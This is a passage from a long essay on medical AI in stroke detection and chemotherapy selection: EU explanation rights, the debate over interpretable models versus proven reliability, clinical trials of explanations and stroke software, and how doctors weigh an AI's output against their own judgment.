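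Article 13 does not require an interpretable model. A black box with good documentation could plausibly comply, although nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will read the word "interpret". The EU has postponed the duty until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation.

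The distinction between the annexes matters even more for patients, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so most medical devices fall outside it. People have this right when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful, and the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients. A lawyer might argue that this includes a stroke alert that moves one patient ahead of others, but that argument would not work for a chemotherapy recommender.

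European data-protection law may offer another route. In a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. But this right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, and in both medical cases a doctor formally decides. The Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it. Nobody has yet established whether the same holds for a stroke alert that a hospital without a brain-imaging specialist follows almost every time.

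## Whether a doctor needs the AI's reasons or only proof that it works

A doctor who receives a stroke alert may know how often such alerts are right without knowing why the software sent this one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough to act on. Some hold that a doctor must know the reasons for a recommendation to follow it responsibly. Others answer that doctors have always used treatments nobody could explain, and that evidence of good results protects patients better than an explanation.

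### The argument for reasons

The argument for requiring reasons is that a doctor must be able to justify the treatment she recommends, and a justification consists of reasons that connect this patient's condition with this treatment. A black-box AI gives an output without such reasons. On this argument, an oncologist who recommends chemotherapy only because the AI did so cannot justify her recommendation.

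Hardly anyone disputes that doctors have a duty to justify treatment. Amann and colleagues connect this duty with the traditional principles of medical ethics that doctors should do what is best for patients and should not harm them. They argue that a doctor can follow these principles only if she can tell when a program's output doesn't fit her patient.

An explanation would help a doctor most when she and the program disagree. Suppose a program recommends chemotherapy for a woman whose tumour the oncologist considers low-risk. If the program shows that it gave most weight to cancer in the lymph nodes, and the pathologist found none there, somebody probably entered the wrong data. If the program doesn't show this, the oncologist has to defer to it or overrule it without knowing which of them is mistaken. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors would defer simply to protect themselves from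 blame.

They do not claim that explanations catch every error. Explanations mainly reveal systematic errors, such as a program repeatedly misjudging patients who were rare in its training data, while random errors are much harder to spot. In discussing the law, they also accept that performance is enough when nobody can provide an explanation. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because the maker of a clot detector could say that the exception covers its product.

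Cynthia Rudin makes a stricter demand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* adds two arguments about how people use a model's output to the objections to post hoc explanations described earlier. Both draw on COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know that the program leaves it out. An oncologist using a recurrence estimate could likewise count a fact twice or not at all because she can't see whether the program has already included it. The Oncotype DX formula is published, so she can see that it has no term for the patient's age.

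Rudin's other argument is that typing errors are more likely in a model with many inputs, and harder to notice when people can't follow the calculation. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype each one 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants' records would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs.

Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions. The rule suits recurrence estimates better than clot detection, for the reasons given earlier. Rudin reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than three simple rules about age and past crimes. She also reports that when she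 helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data.

*No silver bullet* argues that even a simple model, such as a decision tree, may be harder to understand than it looks. In an invented example, a tree checks a woman's age, the tumour's size, its grade and the lymph nodes before it classifies her as "low risk". The grade and the nodes alone may guarantee that result, whatever her age and the tumour's size. An oncologist who reads the four steps in order would then wrongly conclude that all four mattered. A computer can quickly find the smallest set of factors that guarantees the result, but then the oncologist again needs a second program to explain the first.

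### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

The most vulnerable part of the case for reasons is the assumption that a justification must describe how a recommendation was reached. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged this assumption in 2019 with examples from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though how it does so remains uncertain. They could justify prescribing both drugs by the outcomes of patients who took them.

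London's more uncomfortable examples are treatments that came with a good explanation but did not work as expected. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this would make a recurrence less likely. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Later, oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. The reasoning was also plausible, and the treatment also harmed patients. In either period, a doctor could have explained clearly and sincerely to her patient why the treatment should help.

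London also argued that doctors' own decisions are often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses may rely on associations she has learned from experience but cannot fully explain, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her decision. Rejecting recommendations because they are opaque would therefore mean rejecting many made by doctors.

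London concluded that accuracy should come first, and called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Take the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them with a blocked artery, and suppose a black box finds 90 of the blockages and an interpretable model finds 85. Choosing the interpretable model means missing five more. If all five would have qualified for DEFUSE-3, in which thrombectomy left one more patient independent for every 3.6 treated, missing them would leave one or two fewer people independent. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar view, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

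In one reply to the charge of lethal prejudice, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. An accurate program helps nobody if doctors ignore or misread its output, so the systems should be compared by how well doctors do with each. In the stroke example, the less accurate model would be the better choice if doctors acted on 80 of its 85 correct alerts but on only 75 of the black box's 90. The trials described below give little support so far to the idea that doctors behave this way.

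Rudin gives the other reply, that doctors seldom have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra predicts that this choice will arise more often, because interpretable models depend on people's understanding of a disease, which he doubts will grow as fast as data and computing power. Rudin and London would agree about a case in which the two kinds of model performed equally well, since London's argument gives no reason to choose the black box there. They disagree about how often such cases occur, and about who should have to prove that the models don't perform equally well for a given decision.

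### What counts as proof

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person may trust a result if it comes from a process that yields correct results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff can be justified in believing a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculation. A program that was right last time by luck would not justify that belief, because its past success would be little evidence that the next dose is right.

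They list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can vary the model's assumptions to see whether its results depend on an arbitrary choice. They can look at how earlier uses turned out. Experts can also assess the program. For dose-AI, the evidence might include a comparison with doses that pharmacists calculated by hand, a test of how much the dose changes when a blood value changes slightly, and records of side effects.

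Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could serve the same purpose. If a second program explains the first, a doctor needs some reason to believe the second program, and its workings may be just as opaque. Adding a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone, but it does not apply to the models that Rudin recommends, because a doctor who can follow the model's actual calculation needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to transparency than their title suggests, since they would count it as one more sign of reliability.

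They distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the program and put safety first, but the prediction doesn't determine which risk to take. Even complete proof of reliability therefore leaves the doctor to decide on treatment. Blackman, who reviewed the published arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

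### Whether software can be tested like a drug

The comparison with aspirin assumes that a result obtained once will hold again. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Software that doesn't learn from new information still changes through updates. In the English stroke evaluation, hospitals used version 10 or 11 of the Brainomix package, and the maker upgraded it during the study as a matter of policy.

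A program that was once accurate can also become inaccurate when circumstances change. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a toxic factory causes aggressive cancers in one district, and a program correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from that district as serious. Five years later the factory closes, but the program still uses the old pattern and leads surgeons to remove tumours that would never have caused trouble. The error is hard to notice because a patient who stays well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it.

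Doctors also prescribe drugs to kinds of patients that trials often leave out, such as very old people and people with several illnesses. But human chemistry differs little from one hospital to the next, while a scan depends on the machine, its settings and the timing of the dye. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's discontinued treatment recommender, differed between Copenhagen and the New York cancer centre that had helped to train it. A hospital therefore has more reason to retest a program than to repeat a drug trial.

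Repeating the check is hard. If a hospital tests the software on 100 real occlusions and the software finds 90, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. In the Dutch study mentioned earlier, 12% of people with suspected stroke had a large occlusion at the front of the brain. At that rate, the hospital would have to scan more than 800 people to collect those 100 cases, and the maker may have released another version by then.

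Software also differs from a drug like aspirin because people choose how to build it. Doctors could not be blamed for prescribing aspirin without an explanation when none existed. A company that could have built an equally accurate interpretable model, and didn't, has a weaker defense. Amann and colleagues similarly argue that medicine's long reliance on experience does not excuse withholding an explanation that is possible.

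In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply that their list of evidence was never meant to be complete. Developers could, for instance, add a measure of the uncertainty of each output. They also say doctors should at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. A stroke doctor would then need to notice that a patient moved during the scan, but wouldn't need to know how the network processed the blurred image. These additions answer the worry about local conditions fairly well, but they help less with the closed factory, because each output there looks reasonable.

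### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

The strongest example in favour of examining how a model makes its predictions comes from research in the mid-1990s. Several teams tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home with antibiotics. About 10% of the patients died, according to lecture slides by Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. But another program, which learned rules that people could read, produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

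The pattern was real. Doctors thought asthmatic patients with pneumonia were in great danger, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, fewer of them died. A program that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers couldn't tell what else the neural network might have learned, so they chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

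Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They built a model of this form:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of variables

The log-odds are a rescaled probability. Each f is a curve or step that the model learns from the data, and a doctor can look at its graph. Because the model adds the terms, the doctor can also remove or correct one. The model avoided the loss of accuracy seen in the earlier project. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

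The asthma pattern was still there, and Caruana (2022) reports in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk. He remarks that the model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

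An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive treatment and 20% would die without it. A model trained on hospital records predicts a 5% death rate. When developers test it on other records from the same hospitals, 5% of the asthmatic patients have died, so the model scores well. It would score worse if it had not learned that asthmatic patients in these records have a low death rate. Its prediction becomes wrong only after a hospital starts sending these patients home.

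London read the case differently, arguing that the prediction was correct for the question the data could answer and that the mistake was using it for another. He would restrict each system to the exact task researchers have tested it for, and have them compare it with ordinary care in a prospective trial before routine use. Such a trial would have exposed the problem through patients' deaths, whereas reading the model exposed it without risk to anyone. But the doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse, and they might well have accepted a misleading rule about something less familiar.

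The same error can affect chemotherapy selection. In hospital records, women with aggressive tumours are more likely to have had chemotherapy, which prevents some of their relapses. A model that ignores treatment could underestimate how dangerous those tumours are and advise against the drugs that improved the women's outcomes. A clot detector is much less prone to this error because experts label its training scans by whether the artery is blocked, which later treatment does not change. The argument for an interpretable model is therefore stronger for the chemotherapy decision, where such a model is also easier to build.

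### Whether explanations help doctors in practice

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even an approximate explanation can help users understand a black-box AI, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that explanations of individual outputs give false assurance. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, a doctor tends to assume that the network responded to the same feature she would have looked for there. They recommended thorough testing of the system instead.

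In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study in JAMA, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how AI predictions and heat maps affect clinicians' diagnoses. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. For some cases the clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and for others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could highlight features unrelated to the diagnosis when the model was biased.

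Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from that figure were:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the 11-point loss caused by the bad model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If explanations protected clinicians from a bad model, they should have recovered most of that loss. About two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so better training might improve the result. The cases were also written exercises. Clinicians might examine a heat map more closely when a real patient's treatment depends on it, or less closely if they are busy.

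A more specific explanation can help doctors use correct AI advice without helping them reject wrong advice. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 doctors read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, while others saw a more general account of how the system reached its conclusions. When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with the marking and 85.3% with the general account. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with the marking and 26.1% with the general account.

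Explanations can also raise confidence more than accuracy. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma*, tested a system that justified its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Seeing the AI's diagnosis made the 116 participants more accurate. Adding the explanation did not clearly improve their accuracy further, but it made them more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system.

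A 2025 experiment by Hur, Lee and colleagues, *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations Reveals Effects on Clinical Decision Behaviour*, measured how far 63 doctors moved toward a program's advice when ordering blood for surgery. A doctor who plans two units, is advised to order four and changes her order to three scores 0.5 because she has moved half the distance. The average was 0.50 when doctors saw only the advice, 0.61 when they also saw SHAP importance scores, and 0.73 when a written clinical explanation accompanied the scores. The written explanation was persuasive, but the measure doesn't show whether doctors were right to change their orders. A language model's fluent case for a regimen could similarly persuade an oncologist without being correct.

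These experiments tested explanations of black boxes, not Rudin's proposal to replace them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues came closer to testing it in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model, and some of them could see its calculation. Those who saw a short calculation were better at predicting the model's answers but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the calculation also made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants were laypeople pricing flats, so the results may not apply to oncologists. Still, the pneumonia researchers found their error by studying a model at length before anyone used it, which is easier than spotting an error during a consultation.

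### What the English stroke evaluation can prove

If an AI's reasons help doctors so little at the bedside, proof that the system works matters more. In the largest study of stroke software, Nagaratnam and colleagues used data on 452,952 stroke patients in 107 English hospitals. They compared thrombectomy rates in the 26 hospitals that had installed the Brainomix package with rates in the other 81.

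| | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.0 |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.6 |

The thrombectomy rate at the evaluation hospitals doubled, but the software cannot explain the whole increase, because thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere. If the rate had grown only as fast as at the other hospitals, it would have risen from 2.3% to about 3.7% (2.3% × 2.6 ÷ 1.6). The software might explain the remaining 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 140 extra thrombectomies in 14 months. The study's own statistical model gives a similar result, with the odds of thrombectomy rising 24% more at the evaluation hospitals than elsewhere (plausible range 8% to 43%).

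Even this smaller figure is uncertain, because nobody assigned the software to hospitals at random. The evaluation hospitals started with a higher rate and belonged to only four regional networks. If one thrombectomy centre had extended its opening hours, for example, the rate could have risen at every hospital that sends it patients. Taking part in an evaluation may also have led staff to improve their routines. Nagaratnam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such changes from the software's effect.

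On the other hand, the estimate of 0.9 points may be too low. By the end of the later period, 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using stroke AI. If the software helped them, it caused part of the growth that the calculation treats as background.

The researchers also compared patients within the evaluation hospitals. Among patients whose doctors used AI to review their scans, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, severity and other recorded differences, the odds of having a thrombectomy were 57% higher with AI. A stricter method of matching the two groups reduced this to 29%. For patients transferred to another hospital for thrombectomy, the median time before departure was 128 minutes with AI and 192 minutes without it.

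The software may not have caused these differences, because the study has no data on why doctors used it for some patients and not for others. Nagaratnam and colleagues suggest that at some hospitals a doctor may have had to send the scan to the software by hand. A doctor is more likely to do that if she already suspects a large clot. The patients whose scans were sent would then have been more likely to be good candidates for thrombectomy, and would have had more thrombectomies and faster transfers even if the software did nothing. Statistical adjustment can account for severity, which hospitals record, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion.

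Evidence on patients' health is weaker. Slightly more patients left hospital with little or no disability when doctors had used AI (47.1% compared with 45.6%), and 10.5% of patients in each group died in hospital. Data on disability after six months were available for fewer than a quarter of patients, too few to use. Several authors work for Brainomix, including the corresponding author, although the paper states that people independent of the company carried out the analysis.

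The evaluation also tested the whole package, which both reads scans and lets doctors in two hospitals look at the same images at once. Some of the benefit may come from this sharing, which requires no neural network. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the package may not care which part works, but a doctor wondering how much to trust an alert does, because a faster transfer is not evidence that the network is right.

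### Randomised trials of stroke software

Randomisation helps deal with unrecorded differences. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues had four stroke centres in the Houston area switch on a clot detector with a messaging system, one after another in random order. This let them compare each hospital before and after the change while allowing for the general trend. Among 243 thrombectomy patients, the software shortened the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes, with a plausible range of about 4 to 18 minutes.

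That is good evidence that an alert system can save time. The trial found no clear difference in how many patients became independent, but it was far too small to detect one. If each hour of delay lowers the share of patients who become independent by 5 percentage points, as the pooled trial data suggest, saving 11 minutes would raise it by about 1 point. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. The Houston hospitals could perform thrombectomy themselves. The gain might be larger in a small English hospital that has no brain-imaging specialist and must arrange a transfer, but the trial included no such hospitals.

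GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a Chinese trial presented in 2024, was large enough to measure what happened to patients. It randomised 77 hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients. The AI software analysed brain scans, classified the likely cause of the stroke and recommended treatment from guidelines. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the AI hospitals had a new stroke or another serious vascular event, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals, or about one fewer for every 100 patients. This is the kind of proof that London asks for. But it supports a system that helps doctors prevent the next stroke, and is little evidence about detecting the clot that caused the first one.

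In chemotherapy, the TAILORx trial provides comparable evidence for the Oncotype DX score, so an oncologist can rely on a score in the range the trial tested even if she doesn't understand the formula. Researchers have instead mostly compared language models' recommendations with those of tumour boards. When a model recommends a regimen, the oncologist can still look for a trial of that regimen in patients like hers. That evidence would justify the treatment without any proof that the model is reliable, but a persuasive explanation from the model is no substitute if she can't find such a trial.

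## What clinical judgment is and when it should override an AI

A doctor with proof that a program works knows how often to expect it to be right, but she still has to decide what to do for the patient in front of her. Clinical judgment is her reasoning from general knowledge and the facts of the case to what should be done for that patient. In breast cancer, the general knowledge includes trial results and the harms of each drug, and the facts of the case include the woman's tumour, her other illnesses and what she wants from treatment.

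People often use "clinical judgment" more loosely, sometimes to mean intuition, such as a quick sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest. Intuition can be a sign that a doctor has missed something, but it is not yet a reason for any particular treatment.

Judgment also differs from prediction. Researchers can check a prediction, such as "this cancer has a 12% chance of coming back", against what happened to similar patients. That check can't settle whether a patient should have chemotherapy, because two oncologists can accept the same 12% and recommend different treatments.

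Clinical judgment is also different from the legal power to decide. A licensed doctor keeps that power even if she signs whatever the program recommends without reading it, while a medical student may judge well but have no power to order anything. A rule that a human must make the final decision therefore ensures that someone signs off, but doesn't ensure that they have thought about the case.

### Formulas against experts

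In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways to make a forecast from facts about a person. An expert can think the facts over, or a clerk can put them into a formula. Meehl collected about twenty studies on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would reoffend after release. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

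Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison between experts and formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the person.

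Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas an expert's answer varies with tiredness and with the last case she saw. The formula's developers also fitted it to known outcomes. An oncologist can rarely correct her judgment this way, because she can't find out which of her treated patients would have stayed well without chemotherapy.

The findings don't show that any particular AI is better than a doctor. Most of the formulas were simple, and their record doesn't establish how well a neural network will work in a hospital where nobody has tested it. Meehl compared ways of combining facts, not ways of gathering them. Many recurrence formulas depend on a pathologist's judgment of how abnormal the cells look.

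### The broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Keeping the 90% estimate would be unreasonable. The formula has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because the injury is certain, the formula leaves it out, and everyone understands how it affects a trip to the cinema. A doctor's feeling that a patient "isn't the type" to relapse has none of these advantages.

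Broken-leg cases also occur in medicine. A clot detector may correctly flag a blocked artery, but if the patient's old scans show that it has been blocked for years, it may not explain today's symptoms. A woman with a high Oncotype DX score may also have advanced heart failure, which is likely to kill her before the cancer could return. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) describes a program that treats a transgender woman's high oestrogen as a disorder and recommends lowering it, although she is taking the hormone deliberately.

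This exception is easy to overuse. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who see a formula's result and may depart from it usually do worse than if they had always followed it, because they make too many exceptions.

When a program is a black box, a doctor may not know whether it has missed an important fact about her patient, because, as Rudin warned, she can't see which facts it has already taken into account.

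### What judgment adds to a prediction

Meehl could score experts' predictions because a prisoner either reoffended or didn't. A treatment decision is harder to score because it also depends on which outcomes are worth pursuing and what sacrifices they justify.

In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) complain that laws and guidelines demand a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human should do there. Their answer draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill. She argues that the principles medical ethicists often talk of weighing against each other, such as accuracy and explainability, have no common unit, and that a doctor's scrupulousness about consent does not make up for poor care. She compares judgment to solving equations, where each added constraint narrows the answer. An oncologist likewise looks for a regimen that works against the tumour, that the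 patient's heart can tolerate and that the patient is willing to take. Salloch and Eriksen accept that sometimes no option satisfies every constraint.

Salloch and Eriksen also want patients to do some of the reasoning. Doctors usually understand shared decision-making as asking patients for their preferences, but Salloch and Eriksen would treat patients as "fellow workers" who can also notice when something seems wrong. A woman who asks whether anyone entered the heart trouble she had after her last pregnancy may be pointing out a fact the AI lacks, which could justify overriding it.

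Salloch and Eriksen expect that doctors would be less likely to follow a program automatically if they had to answer such questions from patients. But they report that making users more accountable has done little to reduce automation bias, and they cite no trial in which patients' questions worked better. The idea also suits a cancer clinic more than a stroke unit, where the patient may be unable to speak.

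Doctors need a reason beyond their professional status to overrule software. Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue in *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* that a doctor's freedom to decide exists only to serve the patient. If patients demonstrably do better when doctors use a program, doctors have no right to ignore it. But they may, and sometimes must, depart from its recommendation when they have reasons to think it wrong for a particular patient.

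Funer and Wiesing set three conditions for using this freedom: information, competence and voluntariness. The doctor needs to know how good the tool and its training data are, though not necessarily how it produced each output. She needs the skill to combine the output with the rest of the case and to explain the result to the patient. She must also be free to deviate from the output. A hospital can take away that freedom without ordering her to follow the tool, by leaving her no time to check the output or by paying her in a way that discourages checking. Fear of being sued can have the same effect.

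A doctor on night duty who can't read an angiogram has only what she sees at the bedside as grounds for rejecting an alert. Even complete freedom to reject it would not help her judge whether it is right, so she needs a quick way to reach someone who can read the scan.

### Whether an AI can give a second opinion

When doctors are unsure, they ask a colleague. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) ask whether an AI could take the colleague's place. If two equally qualified doctors disagree about the same evidence, each has a reason to be less confident, and the doctor in charge must justify whichever view she adopts. The two doctors can try to settle the disagreement by explaining their reasons to each other.

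A doctor can't do that with a black box, because her reasons have no effect on its output. Letting her adjust its settings wouldn't help either. She would be tempted to keep adjusting them until its output matched her diagnosis, and then it would no longer be a check on her.

Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her own diagnosis first, and she must consult another doctor only if the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers. They wrote the rule for systems that produce a complete diagnosis, but a doctor can disagree with a clot detector in much the same way.

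Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A doctor consults a colleague with an excellent record, who disagrees with her diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They argue that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but she would be foolish to ignore his opinion. The opinion of someone who is usually right is still evidence when nobody can question him about it, and so is the output of a well-tested program.

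The rule saves a second doctor's time whenever the first doctor and the AI agree, and it keeps doctors practising diagnosis. But it makes diagnosis slower, because the software's result is useful only after the doctor has finished her own. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where a diagnosis from software may be better than none.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justification too. A doctor and a program may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and the doctor can't find out which. But if a second doctor must be consulted even when the first agrees with the program, the AI only makes diagnosis slower. Hirmiz replies that people reasonably ask for more proof when someone contradicts them than when someone agrees with them. On this view, agreement from a reliable program is useful even if the program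 gives no reasons.

Having another doctor review a scan when the first doctor and the software disagree is more useful if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that among 100 patients with a blocked artery, the doctor misses 15 and the software misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one or two of the same patients (15% of 10). If both have trouble seeing the same faint clots, they could miss as many as 10 of the same patients. None of the patients missed by both would be sent to another doctor, because the first doctor and the software agreed. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by having a specialist reread a sample of the scans on which they agreed.

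Hirmiz objects instead that the rule wastes the AI's contribution when it is most valuable. If the AI has detected a pattern that no doctor knows about, the second doctor will probably side with the first, and they will reject a correct answer. Hirmiz proposes a "rule of nudge", under which a doctor takes seriously the possibility that a conflicting recommendation is right, without having to follow it. In a dangerous case, she might consult several specialists and report the unexplained recommendation to researchers. If her own plan is unlikely to work and the AI's could do only slight, reversible harm, she might try the AI's. This is sensible advice, but the doctor must still work out how seriously to take the AI, which was the original difficulty.

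In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) doubt that doctors should always settle a disagreement with an AI by deciding whether the doctor or the AI has more authority. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. An AI program recommends a full dose of blood thinner. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding again. The guidelines leave the choice open.

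If Parker simply deferred to the program, she would ignore what she had learned from talking to the patient, but she might miss a useful warning if she simply overruled it. Asking another doctor would take time, and that doctor might prefer yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and the World Health Organization both call for humans to be able to override AI, but such provisions don't specify when humans should do so. They also cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, that seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of comparable accidents with medical AI.

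Instead, they suggest, Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinner, which is a real treatment with a lower risk of bleeding. Other disagreements have no middle option. For example, a stroke team must decide whether or not to try to remove a clot.

### A disputed stroke alert

A stroke alert is more like a test result than a colleague's opinion, and doctors have a standard method for combining a test result with what they already believe. Suppose a doctor has examined a patient with a weak arm and slurred speech. Before anyone opens the angiogram, she puts the chance of a large vessel occlusion at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then the software sends an alert. At 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an alert is nine times as likely with an occlusion as without one (90% against 10%), so she multiplies her odds by nine:

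odds after the alert = 1/4 × 0.90/0.10 = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 are a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

This calculation assumes that her estimate and the alert come from separate evidence. That is roughly true if she has only examined the patient, but not if she reached 20% after studying the angiogram herself, because she and the software then used the same image. The same feature, such as an unusually narrow artery, may have misled both. A scan that leaves a competent doctor unsure is also likely to be harder than average for the software. If the software alerts on 75% of occlusions and 25% of open arteries on such scans, an alert only triples the odds of an occlusion, raising the probability from 20% to 43%.

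A known image artefact, which is a flaw caused by the scanning rather than the patient's arteries, can make the alert even weaker evidence. Suppose the doctor again estimates a 20% chance of a clot from what she finds at the bedside, but she notices that the patient moved during the scan and that the blur crosses the artery exactly where the software marked a clot. If the software alerts on 60% of open arteries with this flaw, the alert multiplies her odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance of a clot to 27%.

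| Situation | Alerts if blocked | Alerts if open | Odds multiplied by | Chance of occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor has only examined the patient | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Doctor has read the same scan | 75% | 25% | 3 | 43% |
| Blur where the software marked the clot | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

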